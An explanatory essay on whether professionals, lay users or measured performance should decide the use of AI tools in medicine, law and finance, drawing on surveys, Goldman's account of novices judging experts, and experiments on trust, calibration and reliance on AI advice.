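# When professionals and the public disagree about whether an AI tool is reliable: whose judgement should decide its use?

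## Trust, reliability and calibration: what the disagreement is about

Artificial intelligence tools now offer guidance on illness, legal problems and money. Some assist doctors, lawyers and financial advisers, and others advise patients, clients and savers directly. Professionals and the public often disagree about how far to trust a given tool. The public sometimes trusts a tool that professionals distrust, or fears one that professionals accept. The disagreement matters in practice when a regulator, employer or company makes a deployment decision, which is a decision to allow, limit or withdraw a tool for a given group of users and tasks. A hospital makes one when it buys software to read X-rays, and so does a bank when it offers its savers a chatbot.

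There are three basic positions on whose judgement should decide whether an AI tool is used. Professionals could decide because they know the work, users could decide because they live with the results, or an institution could set both opinions aside and go by measured performance. Comparing these positions requires distinguishing a few terms that people confuse in everyday speech, above all trust and reliability.

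### One disagreement in each direction

Suppose a man describes a rash to a chatbot, gets a confident answer and cancels his doctor's appointment. His doctor, who would have wanted to look at the skin and ask about his medicines, thinks the chatbot is unfit for the job. The man's trust is common among people who use such tools. Angus Reid Forum USA's *Americans Skip the Bot Doc* (2026) reports a poll of 1,043 Americans in which 88% of those who used AI for health said they trusted it. These users made up only 14% of the sample, or about 146 people. Across the whole sample, 44% trusted it, down from 52% in 2024. People who already trust a tool are the most likely to start using it, so the 88% does not show that use creates trust.

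Breast screening is a case of the opposite kind. In Serbia's national programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a third decides when they disagree. Jovanović, Vukićević and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, held focus groups with 16 radiologists, seven of them still in training, and 17 women of screening age. The radiologists were cautiously positive about AI. They pictured it as an additional reader, or as an alarm for something a tired colleague might miss, and they intended to make the final decision themselves. Most of the women would not trust a mammogram reading by AI. They said that machines break down and that the technology is still developing, and they preferred a doctor partly for their empathy.

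A sample of thirty-three people is too small to show how common this pattern is, and the nine specialists were volunteers from a mammography training workshop. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* reviews studies from the United Kingdom, Sweden, Norway, the Netherlands, Italy and Australia, where women were more welcoming and generally supported AI in breast screening, though British, Dutch and Italian women were less keen on AI that works alone.

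That condition matters for the Serbian result too. The radiologists there were thinking of a supervised assistant, while the women were mostly reacting to a machine replacing the doctor. In *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues (2025) asked 518 screening patients at a Dallas hospital about both arrangements. About 71% preferred AI as a second reader, and 4% were comfortable with AI reading their mammogram alone. Part of an apparent disagreement about a tool can therefore be a disagreement about how a hospital would use it.

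### Professionals, AI specialists and lay users

Surveys often sort people into "experts" and "the public", but the word "experts" covers people with different knowledge. A professional has trained and works in the field that the tool serves, such as a radiologist for a mammogram reader or a solicitor for software that drafts contracts. An AI specialist builds or studies AI systems. A lay user has no training in the field but uses the tool or is affected by its results, like a woman whose mammogram the software reads. The roles change with the tool, so a radiologist who asks a chatbot about her pension is a lay user.

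An AI specialist may understand why a model fails on images from an unfamiliar scanner but have little idea what a missed tumour means for treatment. The reverse may be true of a radiologist. A survey of what "experts" think of medical AI is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know which kind of expert answered.

### Reliability, trust and reliance

Reliability is how often a tool gives a correct or safe result on a stated task, with stated users. A chatbot might be reliable for a doctor who types in a full clinical description but unreliable for a parent who leaves out half the symptoms. A reliability figure also needs to be compared with what people would use if the tool were not available, such as a professional, a web search or nothing. A tool that is right 85 times in 100 is a poor replacement for a specialist who is right 95 times, but much better than a guess.

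Trust is a person's belief that the tool will give good results. Researchers usually measure it with a rating. Reliance is acting on the tool's output, and either can occur without the other. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on human decisions made with AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. An employee whose firm requires the software is in that position. In the poll of health users above, 44% of the sample trusted AI in healthcare but only 14% used it, so at least 30% trusted it without using it.

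How much people say they trust an AI system is only a weak guide to whether they follow its advice. In the experiments in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated how much they trusted an AI system and would rely on it, and the experimenters then recorded whether they followed its advice. The correlation between the two was 0.425, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much people agreed with the advice.

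People can also believe that an AI tool is accurate without trusting it. Of the Dallas patients, 58% thought AI was at least as good as a radiologist at detecting breast cancer, yet almost none would let it read images alone. About three quarters worried about losing contact with the radiologist, and about as many worried about a lack of transparency. In *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, a survey of 1,534 patients at a clinic for women with breast symptoms, 66% preferred a radiologist to review their images even if AI proved more accurate. Accuracy is only part of what these patients want, so their preference is not a mistake about reliability, and no test of accuracy will change it.

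Ozcan and colleagues asked patients what they would do if the radiologist and the AI disagreed. If only the radiologist had raised the alarm, 94% said they would go for further examination, and 93% said they would if only the AI had. People who refuse to let AI make the final decision still intend to act on its warning. The researchers did not observe what patients went on to do.

### Calibration: a worked example

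Calibration is the match between how reliable people think a tool is and how reliable it is. Suppose a tool answers the yes-or-no question of whether a patient needs to see a doctor within a day, and is right in 85 of 100 cases. If patients expect it to be right in 95 cases and doctors expect 60, both groups are miscalibrated. The patients overrate the tool by 10 points, expecting 5 errors where it makes 15. The doctors underrate it by 25 points, expecting 40 errors.

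Miscalibration causes harm when people act on it. A patient who expects 95% accuracy is prone to over-reliance, which means following wrong advice, while a doctor who expects 60% is prone to under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. A patient who wrongly stays at home may end up as ill as one whose doctor overrules a correct warning.

The two expectations differ by 35 points, but the size of the gap doesn't show which group is closer. The doctors would have been nearly right if the tool had been correct in 62 of the 100 cases, and the patients would have been if it had been correct in 94. To find out, someone has to run the tool on the 100 cases and count how many it gets right.

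Two groups can both be well calibrated and still disagree if they have different cases in mind. Suppose 71 of the 100 cases are routine and the tool gets 95% of them right, while the other 29 are complicated and it gets 60% right. Its overall score is still about 85. Patients who have mostly asked it routine questions and doctors who mostly see the complicated cases would each be correct about the cases they know. They would stop disagreeing once they named the task, which is why the definition of reliability includes a task.

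### Spotting the errors

Calibration concerns an average, but a person deciding what to do about one answer needs discrimination, the ability to tell a tool's correct answers from its wrong ones case by case. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures of discrimination that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Both require an experiment in which a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer.

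Relative AI reliance, or RAIR, starts from the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of those cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance, or RSR, starts from the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of those in which the person kept their own answer. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which in words are:

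RAIR = (cases where the person switched to the correct AI answer) ÷ (cases where the person was wrong and the AI right)

RSR = (cases where the person kept a correct answer) ÷ (cases where the person was right and the AI wrong)

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that the best value for both RAIR and RSR is 1. A person who scores 1 on both always follows the AI when it can correct them and never when it would mislead them. The two scores need to be read together, because anyone who copies every AI answer gets a RAIR of 1 but an RSR of 0.

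Now let one person work through the same 100 questions with the same tool. The counts are invented.

| First answer | Tool's answer | Cases | After seeing the tool's answer | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | Keeps the answer | 55 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches in 18 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Holds firm in 5 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | | 78 |

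Her RAIR is 18 ÷ 30, or 0.6, and her RSR is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. She would have had 65 right answers working alone and has 78 with the tool, but the tool by itself would have had 85. If she had chosen the right answer every time she and the tool disagreed, she would have had 95.

Suppose also that she is perfectly calibrated, correctly estimating that the tool is right 85 times in 100. Her behaviour seems to match this estimate, since her final answer agrees with the tool's in 83 cases. Yet she avoids only 5 of the tool's 15 errors, because she knows how often it is wrong but has very little idea when. If her first answer differs from the tool's, she switches to its answer 60% of the time when the tool is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong.

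Knowing the tool's average reliability does not make up for this. If she followed the tool in a random 85% of their disagreements, to match its reliability, she would get about 82 answers right, fewer than if she had always followed it. A group can therefore have an accurate opinion of a tool and still add nothing as a safeguard against its mistakes. A regulator who relies on human oversight to catch errors needs to know the group's RSR, which a survey of the group's opinions does not measure.

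Experiments suggest that people are often bad at telling correct advice from wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice in 40% of cases without an explanation and 38% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations made people somewhat more likely to follow advice, but the experimenters found no sign that this effect was larger for correct advice than for wrong advice.

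Nearly all of this evidence concerns lay users. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured how well people rely on AI when it is right and not when it is wrong, and 20 of those recruited novices, mostly members of the public or paid online workers. Many set tasks that had little to do with what their participants knew. The experiments therefore do not settle whether professionals are better at telling correct AI output from incorrect in their own field, and professionals' claim to decide rests largely on the assumption that they are.

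### What general surveys measure

Most of the figures in public debate come from opinion surveys, which are much less direct evidence of reliability than these experiments. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, compares the views of AI experts and the US public. It reports that 84% of the experts and 44% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care. For its effect on how people do their jobs, the figures were 73% and 23%.

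These numbers reflect what the public and AI specialists expect from AI in the future, so they don't show that professionals trust AI tools and the public does not. They come from *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center study that polled 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October of that year, before two years of rapid change in the tools. Pew asked about AI's effect on the country over the next 20 years, and someone may think today's chatbots are unreliable but still expect AI to have improved medicine by 2044. Pew found its experts among the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, so a cancer doctor who did no AI research could not have been included. Pew did not weight the experts' answers, so their figures describe only the specialists who replied.

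Some items in Pew's questionnaire were closer to reliability, and on these the gap narrows. Asked whether AI today would do better or worse than the people whose job is to make a medical diagnosis, 41% of specialists and 26% of the public chose "better", but almost equal shares chose "worse" (31% and 33%). The public was mainly less sure, with 26% undecided against 9% of specialists. The split was wider on deciding who gets a loan, where 41% of specialists and 19% of the public expected AI to do better. Although the specialists were far more hopeful than the public, they were at least as worried about mistakes, with 70% of them and 66% of the public highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. Neither group was rating a particular tool with a measured score, so we cannot tell from their answers who is better calibrated.

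American opinion of AI has cooled further since. Gallup interviewed 3,270 US adults in early May for its 2026 survey with Bentley University. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39%, and only 9% think it does more good than harm. Among adults under 30, 47% think it does more harm. The share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%.

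In the same survey, by contrast, fewer Americans than in 2023 say that AI does worse than people at giving financial advice (down six points) or medical advice (down five). Most of the shift was to the view that AI does about as well, though Americans on balance still rate it below people at these tasks. The share who see more harm than good was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023, so people came to think AI was more capable without feeling any warmer towards it.

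So the public is not necessarily the more trusting side. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of randomly recruited respondents and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in each. The gap was widest in a Pew survey of June 2026, in which 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Yet Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found in May 2026 that 65% of US adults had used a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Among users, 39% said they were growing overly dependent on these systems for answers.

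## The case for letting professionals decide

Deciding whether people should use a tool requires judging how often it errs and how much harm its errors do. The case for leaving that judgement to professionals starts with their ability to check the tool's answers. A professional can compare an answer with what she already knows, and over the years she sees how many similar cases turn out. Most lay users can do neither. They ask the tool because they don't know the answer, and in many fields they still can't tell whether it was right after acting on what it said.

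If the chatbot calls the man's rash harmless and it fades, he will credit the chatbot, though the rash might have faded anyway. A woman who drafts her will with a chatbot may never learn that the will is invalid, because the defect comes to light after her death. A saver whose fund gains 6% in a year when the whole market gains 10% may feel well advised. All three would be as content with a bad tool as with a good one, so their contentment doesn't show which they have.

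Professionals make mistakes with AI too, but this argument requires only that their trust follows accuracy more closely than the public's does. If it does, a company that cites millions of satisfied users of its medical chatbot has shown only that people like it, and a regulator should give more weight to a few dozen doctors who can recognise a wrong answer.

### The novice and the two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers how a novice can sensibly choose between two apparent experts who contradict each other, without first becoming an expert. The novice has no opinions in the field, or too little confidence in them to use them. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals such as credentials, the experts' interests, and their track records.

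A patient whose doctor and chatbot disagree has much the same problem. Goldman defines an expert as having many true beliefs and the skill to apply them to new questions, and his definition doesn't require a licence. So a chatbot could do an expert's work, but the patient needs some way to tell whether it does.

Listening to the arguments helps a novice less than it seems to, because many of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot check them from personal knowledge. If one side answers every point while the other never manages a rebuttal, that is still some sign of greater expertise. But Goldman warns that quick and smooth replies are a poor sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses produce them too. A chatbot gives such replies every time, whether or not it is right, so a doctor with ten minutes for each patient will often look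 like the weaker debater.

The patient might look for a second opinion. Goldman uses probability theory to show when a second opinion adds anything. In words, the weight of two agreeing experts in favour of a claim is:

(how often the first expert makes the claim when it is true ÷ how often when it is false) × (how often the second agrees with the first when the claim is true ÷ how often when it is false)

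Suppose a doctor labels 80% of dangerous moles and 20% of harmless moles as dangerous. When she calls a mole dangerous, the odds that it is are multiplied by 4, so even odds become 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. If an equally accurate colleague examines the mole independently and agrees, the odds are multiplied by 4 again and the chance rises to 94%. But a colleague who simply repeats her verdict would agree whether it was right or wrong, so the chance stays at 80%.

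Asking a chatbot the same question twice, or asking two chatbots trained on much the same text, is probably closer to repetition than to an independent examination. A million users who trust one chatbot because it writes fluently do not provide a million separate opinions. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) agrees that novices are often wrong to judge a dispute by how many experts take each side, but denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions holds in general, arguing that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even if Coady is right, a patient who uses a second chatbot as a check needs some reason to think it would catch the first one's mistakes.

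Credentials work better. Goldman treats a degree or licence as a form of agreement, in which established experts certify that a trainee has mastered their methods. A general-purpose chatbot has no licence to practise medicine or law. The nearest equivalent is a favourable assessment from professionals who have examined it on the task in question, so a patient who looks for a chatbot's credentials still relies on professionals.

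Novices can often discover experts' interests more easily. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The firm that sells a chatbot profits when people rely on it, but a professional may lose work to it, so evidence about interests rarely settles whom to trust.

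Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Hardly anyone today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who sees someone repeatedly get such predictions right can infer that the person is an expert without being one herself. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs work. Experts with proven track records also train others, which gives a patient a reason to trust a doctor whose own results she has never seen.

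People can judge chatbots by their track records too. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula finds out at once whether it works, and after twenty formulas has a fair idea of the tool's reliability. Someone who asks about a rash or a will gets no such record. The patient also cannot rely on the chain of training that links an unfamiliar doctor to doctors with visible successes. Unless someone who can check the answers has compiled a record, a novice can judge the chatbot only by its manner.

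### Experiments with good and bad advisers

If this argument is right, people who never learn the right answers will trust a bad adviser about as much as a good one. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, and registered their hypotheses before analysing the data. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as which way a helium balloon moves inside an accelerating car. They got about half right.

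Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text, spending up to five minutes on each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was always a large language model (LLM), GPT-4.5. With each participant, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth it always contradicted the participant, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others received no feedback.

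These three experiments tested psychology undergraduates at one American university (123 in the first, 128 in the second and 420 in the third). In the first two, the last question was the one the participant had been least sure about. The third was a harder test of the adviser's influence, because the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of participants who switched.

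| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: least sure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: least sure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: sure and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: sure and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

People followed an adviser with a good record far more than one with a bad record when they had feedback, but the adviser's record made no detectable difference when they had none. The 10-point gap in the last row could be due to chance, so it does not show that people prefer bad advisers.

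Goldman's formula roughly measures how much evidence a user's trust provides. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to have the perfect record or the hopeless one, and the only clue is that one participant followed its last piece of advice. In the third experiment, where participants received feedback, that clue has a weight of 67 ÷ 21, or about 3.2, and raises the chance that the adviser has the perfect record from 50% to 76%. In the second experiment, where nobody received feedback, the weight is 90 ÷ 89, and the chance stays at about 50%.

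People without feedback noticed some individual errors. When the adviser contradicted them in the first four conversations of the second experiment, 83% deferred to the adviser that was always right and 53% to the one that was always wrong. But those who had spotted some of the false claims trusted the adviser no less by the end. When asked how often the adviser had been wrong, they gave the one that was always wrong the same average score as the one that was wrong half the time.

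The 67% in the table is the share of participants who gave up a correct answer because an adviser they had learned to trust was wrong. Their relative self-reliance was only 33%, against 79% among people who had learned that the adviser was bad. Feedback improved their calibration, but most of them still missed the adviser's one error. Professionals who work with a mostly accurate tool face the same danger.

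The fourth experiment compared an LLM, this time GPT-5, with human advisers. The researchers recruited 386 American adults online, of whom 263 answered questions and received feedback, while the rest acted as advisers. Participants ended up with the LLM's answer in 83% of conversations and with the human's in 65%, including conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. On the last question, where the adviser always disagreed, an LLM with a perfect record persuaded over 90% of people and one with a mixed record persuaded 55%. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%.

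The human advisers were participants with no special knowledge, and they often had to defend assigned answers that they did not believe. The LLM's messages were also about four times as long. The gap between 83% and 65% therefore doesn't show that people would follow a chatbot over a doctor.

A larger limit is that all four experiments differ from real use. The researchers told the advisers what to argue, and they told the LLM to be as persuasive as it could and allowed it to lie. Commercial chatbots mostly err by accident, and none is wrong every time. The participants had nothing at stake and held only five short conversations in one sitting. Over months of real use, people might learn more, or they might learn less because they would rarely find out which answers had been wrong. The experiments do establish that when nobody corrects users, how much they rely on advice can stop depending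 on how accurate it is.

### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

A user who gets no feedback might still judge an answer by the reasons that come with it. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested how well that works in their paper *When AI Persuades*. In their study, 205 people from an American university and an online work platform each saw 40 exam-style questions, with an AI's answer and a fluent explanation for each question. Thirty of the answers were wrong. People rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave their main reason for the rating.

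People based about 65% of their trust ratings on the explanation. Those ratings averaged 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. On questions about biology, medicine and health, people trusted the wrong answers more than the right ones (5.10 against 4.76). On social science and law, they trusted the right answers more (5.04 against 3.92). The most persuasive explanations for wrong answers typically combined citations, statistics or formal proofs with a neutral tone, so they looked like the work of an expert. Goldman's warning about smooth performance evidently applies to written explanations too.

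People judged answers better when they relied on what they already knew, rating their trust in right answers at 5.76 and in wrong ones at 4.47. This is the experiment's best support for professional judgement, but knowledge raised trust in right answers by more than a point and hardly lowered trust in wrong ones. A professional who is there to catch a tool's errors has to recognise the wrong answers.

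The study had too few self-described AI experts, and too few people with no familiarity with AI, to compare their trust in wrong answers reliably. Experts gave wrong answers an average rating of 4.17, against 4.68 from the unfamiliar group, but the analysis covers about 37 ratings per person, so the experts' 187 ratings come from roughly five people and the unfamiliar group's 38 from roughly one. Nearly everyone else was slightly, moderately or very familiar with AI, and in these groups trust in wrong answers did not fall as familiarity rose (4.31, 4.44 and 4.46).

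Differences by education were firmer. People with a bachelor's degree rated wrong answers 0.56 points below right ones, while people with some college or an associate degree rated them only 0.19 points below. But Fan and colleagues recruited no trained doctors, lawyers or financial advisers. Knowledge of AI is also an AI specialist's expertise, so it would not show that a lawyer can spot a bad legal answer.

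### When professionals approve a tool that the public fears

When people get no feedback on an AI tool's accuracy, their fears about it are weaker evidence of whether it is reliable, just as their trust is. In the Serbian study, radiologists were open to AI as an additional reader of mammograms, while most of the women would not trust a reading by AI. A woman usually learns only the result of her scan. If the software has missed a tumour, she may find out years later, and she cannot compare its work with a radiologist's on other women's scans, so her distrust would be the same whether the software was excellent or poor.

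Anyone who discounts the chatbot user's trust for this reason must also discount her distrust. If the radiologists have examined the software and judge it safe, this position implies that the hospital should use it.

Letting professionals decide is easiest to defend when they have the last word on reliability and patients remain free to decline the tool. Some objections, such as a preference for a human doctor, have nothing to do with accuracy. A radiologist's training equips her to judge how often software misses tumours, but not how much a patient should value a doctor's attention.

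Professionals also know a tool mainly through their own use of it. Radiologists who approve software as a second reader have not judged how it would perform in an app that sends results straight to women at home. Reliability depends on the users as well as the task, so professionals' approval covers only the uses they have examined.

### Feedback or professional status?

The experiments that support this position also provide the main objection to it. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the students who learned to distrust the bad adviser came from the same pool as the others and were no better qualified. The difference was that the researchers told them the right answers. Participants who rated their own knowledge of physics, logic or probability more highly gave more accurate first answers, but they were no better at resisting the adviser. Only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced",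 so the result is weak evidence about trained professionals, but it does suggest that some knowledge of a field is not enough to resist bad advice.

Professionals also vary in how much feedback they get. A surgeon soon sees whether a wound has healed, but a family doctor may never hear what became of a patient who moved away. A contract can go decades without a dispute to test it, and a financial adviser's clients may do well because the market rose rather than because the advice was good. Neither of these studies measured how much feedback working professionals receive, so it is an assumption that they receive more than the public does.

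Feedback on one's own work also differs from feedback on a tool. A doctor who overrules a correct warning may see the patient recover anyway and conclude that the software was wrong. A lawyer who refuses to use AI for research never sees its good answers. Professional distrust, like public trust, can therefore persist for lack of evidence against it.

Credentials don't guarantee expertise either. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the real expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt despite their many qualifications. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi goes further, arguing that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts are prone to much the same biases. Because this claim is about uncertain judgements, it doesn't apply to the many questions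 that a professional can settle with a test or a reference book.

Defenders of the position can reply that professionals also get feedback through their training. Teachers mark a medical student's answers for years, and much of what she learns comes from studies that measured how patients fared. She can apply that knowledge to a patient she will never see again. This is a good reply when a tool's mistake contradicts something the profession has already established, such as the safe dose of a common drug.

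The case for letting professionals decide is weaker when the mistake looks like competent work. When Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments, people whose first answer was right were harder to mislead if they were more confident, but the researchers estimated that about 60% of those who were 90% confident still gave way to the LLM. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The questions were deliberately tricky, and a professional's confidence in her own field may be more justified, but the experiments did not test that.

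Professionals therefore have the strongest claim to decide when they find out whether the tool's answers were right, and a regulator can ask whether they do. A radiologist who has read 500 scans with the software, and later learned which women had cancer, is in a better position to judge it than her patients or an equally qualified colleague who has never used it.

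## The case for letting users decide

People who would let users decide argue mainly that users know their own alternatives and bear the consequences of a tool's errors. A professional who has checked 500 of a tool's answers knows how often it errs, but she doesn't know what each user would do without it. A man with a rash knows whether a doctor can see him this afternoon or whether he faces a six-week wait and a fee he can't afford, and he is the one who will be ill if the chatbot is wrong. Supporters also argue that professionals have a poor record of judging algorithms and stand to lose income and status when a tool does their work.

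### What users would do without the tool

Suppose professionals err in 10% of cases, and lay people err in 30% without help and 18% with an AI tool. A professional who compares the tool's users with herself sees 8 more errors per 100 cases, while someone who can't reach a professional sees 12 fewer than he would make by guessing.

Let p be the share of users who had no professional to turn to. Before the tool arrives, the error rate for everyone together is:

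10% × (1 − p) + 30% × p = 10% + 20% × p

If everybody switches to the tool, the error rate becomes 18%. Errors therefore fall only if 10 + 20p is more than 18, so p has to be more than 8 ÷ 20, or 40%.

Usually only some people switch. The others make as many errors as before, so the 40% threshold applies only to the switchers. If 40 of 100 switchers had no help before and 60 gave up a professional, the 4.8 errors avoided by the first group would be cancelled out by the 4.8 added by the second. The table shows the results for four towns of 100 people, where each person has one case to settle.

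| No professional available | Who switches to the tool | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people | Everyone | 14 | 18 |
| 20 people | All 20, and 20 of the other 80 | 14 | 13.2 |
| 60 people | Everyone | 22 | 18 |
| 60 people | 15 of the 60, and 30 of the other 40 | 22 | 22.6 |

A regulator who knew only how many people lacked a professional could ban a tool that helps or approve one that harms. Users can decide without that number because each person knows whether she has a professional, and if only those without one switched to the tool, errors would fall in every town.

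The threshold also falls as the tool improves. If lay users of a new version erred in 12% of cases, errors would fall as long as more than 10% of switchers had no professional. If lay users erred less often than the professional, everyone who switched would gain.

Users can also have a good reason to choose an AI tool over a professional. Suppose a lawyer charges $200 and the tool is free. If hiring her prevents 8 errors in 100 cases, she is worth her fee only when a mistake would cost her client more than $2,500 (200 ÷ 0.08). The tool is therefore a better choice for a driver with a $60 parking ticket, but not for a family about to lose its home. The client usually knows better than the lawyer what a mistake would cost him.

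The argument is weakest in assuming that users know the tool's error rate is 18%. They know their alternatives, but they may have little idea how often the tool errs, and Jones and colleagues found that people who never learn the right answers follow a bad adviser about as readily as a good one. If a woman who has a doctor believes that the chatbot errs in only 5% of cases, she will switch to it and make more errors. A man who has no doctor will refuse to use it if he believes that it errs in 35%, and so will keep making errors he could have avoided.

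### Professionals who rejected good algorithms

Professionals can misjudge a tool too. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies of predictions such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that statistical formulas beat human forecasters. The experts concerned were sceptical, as Logg, Minson and Moore recount in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). A 2000 review of 136 studies supported Meehl, finding that algorithms outperformed human forecasters by about 10% on average.

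Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested one possible reason for the resistance: people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In three of their five studies, participants acted as admissions officers and predicted from application data how well business students had done, and a statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw how the model, a human forecaster or both had performed on 15 students. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or on a person's.

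The model's predictions were clearly better, correlating at 0.53 with the students' actual results, against 0.16 for the human predictions. In the other two studies, which used airline passenger numbers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of those who saw both perform, 83% saw the model beat the human. Seeing the model's errors lowered participants' confidence in it, but seeing the human's larger errors mostly did not lower their confidence in the human.

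This casts doubt on the idea that whoever sees a tool's results can judge it best. A doctor who learns about every error her diagnostic software makes may judge it harshly for mistakes she would forgive in a colleague. But the participants were students and online workers, so the studies show a general tendency that professionals may share.

Logg and colleagues found the opposite habit, which they called algorithm appreciation, in people who had not yet seen any errors. They measured how far people moved their estimates towards advice. For example, someone who first guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 152 has moved 45% of the way. Participants moved that far on average when told the advice came from an algorithm, but only 30% when told the same number came from other people. In another experiment, 66% of participants preferred to have their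 bonus depend on an algorithm's estimate instead of their own.

Logg and colleagues gave 70 US national security professionals the same four problems as 301 online workers: the photograph and three forecasts, about Tesla's sales, sanctions over a cyber attack and Britain's exit from the European Union. The professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs, gave little weight to advice from any source. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice came from people. When it came from an algorithm, the online workers forecast better because the professionals had largely ignored it.

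The accuracy result is based on three forecasts, and in one of them the advice was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened. The groups differed in age and sex as well as expertise. The professionals also discounted human advice, so their mistake looks more like overconfidence in their own judgement than distrust of machines.

Both papers are now dated. Their algorithms were a statistical model and an average of other people's estimates, and neither could explain its estimates or argue for them. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found that consumers were, on average, slightly averse to AI, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but that this aversion depends heavily on context and is changing fast. MIT Sloan reports a similar review of more than 160 studies, in which people preferred AI when they thought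 it was more capable than a human and the task didn't call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales.

Newer evidence still shows professionals making little use of good advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports on non-experts who judged art and on a professional dermatology task. Relative AI reliance averaged 0.31 among the non-experts and only 0.10 in the dermatology task, while relative self-reliance averaged 0.67 and 0.85, respectively. The dermatology participants were therefore misled by bad advice less often than the non-experts, but they also benefited less from good advice.

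Whether such caution helps depends on how often the AI is right when it and the person disagree. Suppose there are 40 disagreements in which one of them is right. If the AI is right in 30, people who behave like the dermatology participants gain 3 correct answers by switching to the AI's answer and lose 1.5, while people who behave like the non-experts gain 9 and lose 3. If the AI is right in only 10, the cautious group gains 1 and loses 4.5, and the others gain 3 and lose 10. The two groups also did different tasks, so the figures can't show that training made the dermatology participants cautious.

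### Skilled quiz players with AI teammates

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied how 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams used AI in two tournaments. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI agents with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The final answers were right 82% of the time, compared with 43% for the teams' first answers and 59% for a randomly chosen agent.

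The teams failed to use good advice more often than they followed bad advice. They did not adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of 998 opportunities, or about 39 times. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI in 1.7% of 666 cases, or about 11 times. Most of the missed answers came from teams that were sure of a wrong answer. These teams missed the correct AI answer 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for teams that were unsure.

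The 1.7% figure understates how easily the players could be misled, because in 604 of the 666 cases at least one agent agreed with the team's correct answer. In the 62 cases where neither did, the teams abandoned their correct answer 13% of the time. An agent's agreement could also do harm, as teams missed the right answer in 20 of the 31 cases where one agent shared their wrong one.

Stronger teams tended to reject too much advice and weaker teams to accept too much, though nine teams can only suggest a pattern. In another part of the game, teams could silence an AI teammate that kept answering wrongly, and the experts' distrust usually helped them. Eight of the nine teams scored more by silencing it than they would have by leaving it on. The exception was a strong team that silenced its agents too readily.

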